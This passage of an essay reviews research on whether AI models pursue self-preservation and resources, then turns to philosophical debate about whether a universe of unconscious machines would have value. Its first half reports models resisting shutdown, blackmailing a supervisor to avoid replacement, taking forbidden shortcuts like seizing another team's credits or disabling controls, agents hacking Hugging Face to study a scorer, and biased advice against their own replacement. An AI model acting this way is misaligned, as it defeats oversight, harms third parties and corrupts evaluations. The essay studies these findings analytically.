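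This is good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, since a model with such a desire wouldn't lose it just because someone clarified the instructions. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, since the models may have protected themselves in order to finish the task. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to incomplete tasks in the title of their paper. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) likewise attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation.

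The dispute is then mostly about whether clear instructions are enough. If they are, people can tell each AI that allowing shutdown comes first. Some alignment researchers reply that shutdown is only one of many things an AI might find it useful to prevent, and that nobody can list them all in advance. The problem could also arise without a lasting desire to survive, because an AI could work out anew in each task that it has to stay on to finish.

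### A shortcut that doesn't help

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, partly to see whether they would drop a behaviour once it stopped being useful, as an agent would if the behaviour were only a means to an end. Each model was given seven realistic office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the controls that were about to end a job. The researchers created eight variations of each task by changing the rules and circumstances, and ran each model three times on every variation, for 1,680 runs in all.

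The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Each condition covered 210 runs, and the rates that the researchers report correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| The rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| The rules forbid it and success is critical | 4 |
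| The rules are vague | 14 |
| The rules allow it | 17 |
| The rules allow it, but it doesn't help with the task | 1 |
| The rules forbid it and the official procedure can't work | 37 |

The comparison between 17 and 1 is the most relevant to the drives. If the models had wanted credits or continued operation for their own sake, they would have had some reason to take them even when this didn't help with the task, but they almost never did. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the number of cases from 4 to 37.

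In most cases, the model tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when that failed. When the cloud service was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

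A much larger incident followed a similar pattern. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had, by mistake, received problems that could not be solved in the intended way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work.

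Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that some agents wanted shared computing infrastructure or login credentials. The agents sought these resources as part of an effort to pass the test. Some ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer, which an agent that valued its survival above everything else would not do. The evidence for their motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The damage was real whatever their motives, and about 700 agents took part.

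### Self-preservation without a task

Some results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most still used blackmail.

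Like the chess machine, a model that protects itself only as a means to its goal should give way to a better system with the same goal. Some of the models' reasoning fit that rule, because it included doubts that the replacement shared their priorities. But other reasoning went straight to the claim that self-preservation was critical. The researchers couldn't tell how much a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion of the scenario each contributed.

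*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models for a bias they might not report. Each of its 1,000 scenarios was about whether to replace an AI system with one that performed slightly better. A model considered every scenario twice, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often it recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

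Most models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 78% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would do it 25% of the time, but it would also reverse itself in the opposite direction 25% of the time, which almost never happened. The models mentioned the risks and costs of switching when they were the old system, but dismissed them when they were the new one.

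This shows that a role can bias a model's advice, but it isn't clear that the bias is towards survival. A lawyer who argued for each side in turn would produce the same pattern without any concern for her own survival. The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that the bias isn't a calculated drive to survive. Qwen3-30B showed the bias in 77% of scenarios in its ordinary version and 33% in the version trained to reason first. If the models had worked out that they needed to survive to reach their goals, more reasoning might strengthen the bias.

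Models may also have picked up a protective attitude from human writing. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve *other* models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect loved ones and strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Under either explanation, a model could protect another without needing it for some further goal. Behaviour that looks like one of Omohundro's drives can therefore have a different cause, and an attachment copied from people would be closer to a final value or a habit than to a means.

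### Whether the models have preferences at all

It makes sense to ask what a model wants for its own sake only if its preferences are stable enough to describe. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models do have coherent value systems, which emerge in training and go beyond repeating the biases of their data. The method is to test whether a utility function fits a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes.

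Coherence here is a real finding because random choices wouldn't produce it. If a model tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes, A, B and C, there would be eight equally likely patterns of choices. Two of these are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and no utility function could fit them. Random choices would therefore make about a quarter of triples circular. If a model's choices contain far fewer circles than that, a ranking of some kind lies behind them.

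It is less clear whether the ranking reflects real preferences or predicts what a model will do. A model that has to pick one of two options will give an answer even if it has no preference, and it may draw on what people in its training data tend to prefer. It also may not act on the ranking when it has a task to do. The role-swapping experiment shows that a few words about the model's position can reverse its choice. In the shutdown tests, models obeyed the same instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. A maximiser with a settled goal has no reason to respond differently based on where an instruction appears, unless it can learn something from the placement.

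Perhaps the models have fairly stable opinions about which outcomes are better, but much less stable dispositions to act on them. That would make them poor examples of a maximiser. It would also fit Omohundro's description of limited minds that have not yet made their preferences consistent. These experiments can't show which preferences such a mind would settle on if it did.

### From these agents to a maximiser

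Thorstad accepts that some future AI systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers prevent it. But he doesn't think the present evidence shows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The shutdown test used a single task, a mathematics quiz with little potential for harm, and most of the resistance that continued despite a clear instruction came from one model. An AI that cared about people even slightly would have a reason to let them stop a catastrophe, and that reason doesn't apply to a quiz. This is a convincing criticism of inferring from the test that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But it gives no reassurance about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and we can't learn how likely developers are to build one by testing models trained to be helpful.

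Low rates in tests are also limited evidence of safety. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but if its true rate on such tasks were 1.8%, it would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in 168 independent runs. At a 1.8% rate, a model doing a million similar tasks a day would take about 18,000 shortcuts daily.

A capable agent might also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and in ten of them it took no shortcut. They couldn't detect suspicions that a model didn't write down. This probably matters little for most of the present results, but it would matter a great deal for a maximiser, which could expect people to change its goal if they discovered it.

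The effect of blocking the official procedure may be the most useful result for thinking about a maximiser. When that procedure was open, the models used it to complete their tasks in about 96% of runs, and few of them looked for another way. An agent can usually finish an office task within the rules, but a paperclip maximiser's task never ends. Even after using everything that people allowed it, it would have a use for their resources too. Sooner or later it would therefore have no permitted way to continue, which is the situation in which today's models broke the rules most often. It would stay in that situation for as long as anyone else had something it could use.

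## What "empty" and "purpose" mean, and for whom

If an AI took everything in the galaxy that anyone else could have used, people who agreed about exactly what it had done might still disagree about whether it had left the galaxy empty. For example, all the humans and animals might be gone, while unconscious machines build ever more intelligent machines and use no resources on trivial goals such as making paperclips. Someone could know every physical fact about this galaxy and still not know whether anything in it was worth having.

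### Judging a galaxy of machines

If value depends on experience, the galaxy is worthless, because nothing there feels good or bad to anyone. Making the machines more intelligent would not change this, since no one would benefit. The loss is the good lives that could have been there instead.

If value depends on what agents want, a galaxy where each machine wants a more intelligent successor and gets one may be full of value for the machines. This depends on whether the machines really want anything. A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets too cold, but few people think that reaching the right temperature is good for the thermostat. The machines do far more than that, since they predict, compare and choose. People who think wanting is just choosing consistently will say that the machines want things, while people who think it involves feeling something will disagree and again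 call the galaxy worthless.

The machines also need to want something for its own sake. If each wants a better successor only so that the successor can build a better one, the result is the endless series of means that Aristotle described, and no machine ever gets anything it wants for its own sake. If they want greater intelligence as an end, as Land expected, every generation gets some of what it wants.

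Others think value is objective, meaning that some things are good whether or not anyone wants or approves of them. They then have to say which things are good, and two philosophers who held this view disagreed about whether a world without minds could be good.

### Moore's two worlds

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick went through the lasting things that people call good and found none that seemed good apart from some consciousness or feeling. He wrote that nobody would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no one could ever look at it. In his view, people who call beauty objective mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without any minds.

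Sidgwick accepted that someone may care about the growth of knowledge without caring who has it. But he thought that knowledge can exist only in minds, and that seeking it is reasonable only so far as it makes people happier or better. By his standard, a galaxy of machines storing ever more accurate scientific theories would contain no knowledge unless the machines had minds.

G. E. Moore replied in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did think it rational to produce beauty that nobody would see. He imagined one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and another that was a heap of filth, and supposed that no human being had ever lived in either or ever could. Moore still thought that it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable.

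He admitted that nobody was likely to face this choice. Someone would come fairly close if they knew that an AI was about to end all conscious life and they could influence only whether it left behind forests or scrap metal.

It is hard to consider the two worlds without picturing them, and a reader who does so enjoys the mountains and is disgusted by the filth. Moore can stipulate that the worlds have no observers, but he can't stop the reader from acting as one, so the preference most people feel for the beautiful world is only weak evidence for his view.

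In *Chapter VI* of the same book, however, Moore wrote that by far the most valuable things we know are affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Compared with the consciousness of beauty, he wrote, the value of beauty that nobody sees is "so small as to be negligible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), his later *Ethics* (1912) implies that unseen beauty has no value, because it holds that everything good in itself involves some consciousness. His earlier view resembles one that some environmental philosophers now hold about wild nature.

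So a belief in objective value doesn't settle what the machine galaxy is worth. Sidgwick would say it was worth nothing, and Moore in 1903 would have said it was worth a little if the machines happened to be beautiful. Moore approached such questions by imagining a universe that contained only the thing in question, which keeps us from confusing its value with its usefulness. A more intelligent machine sounds like a good thing partly because people have so many uses for one, but the imagined galaxy has no people to use it.

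Moore also explained how consciousness could be necessary for nearly all value without being the only thing that has any. He thought that a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately. If someone admires a beautiful landscape that really exists, the value of the whole situation is

*a* + *b* + *c*

where *a* is the value of the admiration by itself, *b* is the value of the landscape by itself, and *c* is an extra amount that appears only when the two go together. Suppose *a* is 20, *b* is 1 and *c* is 30. The total is 51. If the admirer disappears, only 1 is left, and if the landscape was imaginary all along, 20 is left. The landscape therefore adds 31 to a universe with somebody in it, although it is worth hardly anything alone.

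With numbers like these, an AI that spared the mountains and one person who loved them would leave a far better universe than one that spared only the mountains. Moore's view also supports a milder verdict than Yudkowsky's on a universe of blissful illusions. Moore imagined someone who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for ever, although none of it is real. He judged this greatly inferior to the real thing, partly because the person's beliefs would be false, but he still counted the enjoyment as a great good.

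### The exchange over "valueless"

The same disagreement came up in 2026 in the discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues that competition favours agents that pursue intelligence itself. The essay's author agreed with a reader that peaceful coexistence with humans is unlikely. The author therefore isn't much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the fate of humans, but they disagree about whether the universe would have lost its value.

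Yudkowsky claims that value is fragile. The essay's author largely accepts this for *human* values, at least if they mean the exact moral outlook of people in the twenty-first century. But the author doubts that value in general is fragile, because human brains may not be the only things able to steer the universe towards understanding and beauty. The author says people who predict doom slide from "humans are no longer biologically central" to "the universe is a valueless void".

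In the discussion, the author called a universe organised around paperclips valueless because paperclips are "dead residue". The author said a universe organised around growing intelligence and agency would be different, because that growth is the only process we know of that can generate new value. A reader asked whether "value" meant something exciting, or a world the author would want to live in. The author replied that it meant the universe would contain things that the most intelligent agent available judged interesting.

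That definition makes the claim about paperclips harder to defend. In a universe run by a paperclip maximiser, the maximiser is the most intelligent agent available, and it would judge the paperclips excellent. The author could answer that excellent isn't the same as interesting, or that no agent so intelligent would still care about paperclips. But the second answer is a prediction about what agents will come to want, and if it turned out to be false, the definition would give the author no reason to call the paperclips valueless.

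The definition also makes value subjective in Moore's sense. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), he called a view subjective if it held that calling a thing beautiful means only that some person or group has, or would have, a certain feeling towards it. In this definition, there is a single, very intelligent judge. If the author means instead that this judge would recognise value that was already there, we need a reason to think that intelligence improves an agent's judgement of value as it improves judgement of chess positions.

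One critic agreed that it would be good for people to become much more intelligent, but only because the minds involved would be human. Intelligence alone needn't bring what this critic most wanted to protect, such as a future where nobody tortures or kills beings that can feel, and where many minds grow freely and seek each other out for love, play and conversation. The critic thought these hopes came from our species' particular history and that most AIs wouldn't share them.

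Another participant, who was sympathetic to Land, replied that what is good is a separate question from what somebody wants, just as the answer to a sum doesn't depend on what the person adding it up thinks it is. This participant cared more about humans than other animals largely because humans think better, and might care as much about dogs if they were as clever as people. On this view, it would be odd to value intelligence only in humans.

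The dog example is a poor test of whether someone values intelligence alone, because a clever dog would presumably still have feelings. A better test would ask about intelligence without feeling, as in the machine galaxy or a clever dog that felt nothing. I suspect many people who would welcome a clever dog with feelings would be indifferent to one without them.

The critic answered that universality counts in a value's favour only with people who already prefer universal values. Saying that intelligence matters more than local attachments because intelligence is good doesn't give them much of a reason. The other participant replied that the critic had no ultimate foundation either, which seems right. But when the critic asked whether a being could become less valuable as it grew more intelligent, the participant gave examples, such as an AI that tortured people or killed off alien species.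 If torture can outweigh intelligence, then intelligence is one good among several, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much the others count.

Moore's best-known argument is that, for any property science might study, we can agree that a thing has it and still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. He used this against Herbert Spencer, who drew his ethics from evolution. We can likewise accept that each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last and still ask whether the galaxy is getting better. If "better" meant "more intelligent", the question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

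Many philosophers reject Moore's argument. Water turned out to be H₂O although the two words differ in meaning, and goodness might similarly turn out to be intelligence. Moore's defenders reply that chemists identified water by finding what explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves, whereas goodness isn't defined by what it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nothing like a consensus. Moore's question is equally awkward for the critic, since we can also ask whether what humans would approve of after long reflection is good.

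Perhaps both sides are right, because the galaxy is good for the machines and bad for people. Moore thought this made no sense, because he believed a thing can't be good from one point of view and not from another, just as it can't be square from one and not from another. In his view, "good for the machines" could only mean that something simply good is located in them. Many philosophers now treat well-being as separate from goodness, which lets them say that one outcome is good for some and terrible for others. They still have to decide how to weigh the machines' good against everyone else's.

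If "valueless" only reports the speaker's own disapproval, the author and the critic don't contradict each other. One approves of a future, the other doesn't, and both reports can be true. Moore took this as a reason to reject such views, since people who argue about value seem to disagree. The philosopher Charles Stevenson later suggested that moral judgements express attitudes instead of reporting them, so two judgements can conflict even if neither is true. On his account, the author and the critic were in conflict over which future to bring about, and that conflict could continue whatever anyone discovered about AI.

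### A purpose of the universe's own

Some philosophers think the universe has a purpose that nobody inside it supplied. Thomas Nagel came close to this view in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). In *The Core of 'Mind and Cosmos'* (2013), he explained that modern physics began by leaving the mind out of its description of the world. A complete physical account of a brain therefore omits what an experience is like for the person having it. Since evolution produced conscious beings, he concluded that it must be more than a physical process. He suspected that mind is a basic aspect of nature, and didn't believe that God had intervened.

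The book then proposed what The Law School Magazine's *A Big Bang* calls a "natural teleology", which might lead the universe towards particular outcomes without a divine force. One such outcome would be beings able to understand the universe. An AI that replaced every mind with unconscious machines would frustrate this tendency but not remove it, just as a dam stops a river from reaching the sea without changing gravity.

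Readers can accept Nagel's argument that consciousness is a basic aspect of nature without accepting that the universe has a purpose. Mass is also a basic aspect of nature, but that doesn't mean the universe aims to have more of it.

Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, starts from physics in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). In *Purposeful universe*, he points out that certain constants had to fall within a very narrow range for life to be possible. If the constant that governs the accelerating expansion of the universe had been a little larger, no two particles would ever have met, and if it had been negative, the universe would have collapsed within a split second. He puts the odds of getting suitable constants by chance at less than 1 in 10¹³⁶, and concludes that something fundamental in reality is directed towards life.

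The usual alternative is that there are vast numbers of universes with different constants, and that living things can find themselves only in one suitable for life. Goff compares this reasoning to walking into a casino, seeing a woman win again and again at roulette, and concluding that the casino must be full. Other players make it more likely that *somebody* will have such luck, but they don't change her chances. Philosophers still dispute whether the comparison is fair, and Goff himself long preferred the many-universes explanation.

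Goff's argument also relies on value being objective. The constants that allow life also allow paperclips, because stars make the iron that paperclips need. Goff singles out life because, he says, it has objective value, so a universe with people who can fall in love is much greater than one with only hydrogen. Anyone who thinks that things are valuable only because agents want them has less reason to find the constants suspicious, because there were no agents when the constants were set.

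Goff prefers the view that the universe is a conscious mind with goals. If he is right, no AI could leave the universe without a conscious being, because the universe itself would be one. The machine galaxy would be a setback for the universe's goals.

In traditional theism, the purpose of the universe is whatever God created it for. Goff discusses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's argument that God allows danger and suffering because people could not otherwise show real courage or compassion. Goff objects that a good God would have no right to use people in this way, any more than a doctor may kill one patient to save five. On Swinburne's view, an AI that left a galaxy of unconscious machines would have defeated part of God's purpose, because the galaxy would contain no courage or compassion. But the AI could not change God's reasons for creating the universe, and presumably could not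 make God any worse. Sidgwick noted that theologians recoil even from the idea that human worship makes God better.

A cosmic purpose might also have nothing to do with people. In an interview with Five Books, Goff describes a view that the philosopher Tim Mulgan calls ananthropic purposivism, in which humans are an accidental by-product on the way to some greater form of life and intelligence. An AI that displaced us might then serve the universe's purpose, but only if it was the kind of intelligence the universe was heading for.

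Naturalists, who think that nature is all there is and that it has no aims, reply that purposes exist only where agents have them. Rivers tend to reach the sea, but a river that dries up in a desert hasn't failed at anything. A tendency is a purpose only if something makes one result count as success and another as failure, and naturalists know of nothing that does this except creatures with goals, or the people who design and use things. Goff acknowledges that, for some people, a purpose without a mind directing it makes no sense.

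If naturalists are right, the universe never had a purpose of its own for an AI to remove. An AI could still destroy people's purposes, such as raising children or finishing a symphony. In the naturalist view, the only other purposes that have ever existed are those of other animals and perhaps of machines.

A cosmic purpose would not determine what people should do either. Moore's question applies here too, because we can learn that the universe is directed towards something and still ask whether that thing is good. If Mulgan's view were true and the universe were moving towards replacing us with a greater intelligence, people who loved their children would still have a reason to try to prevent that.
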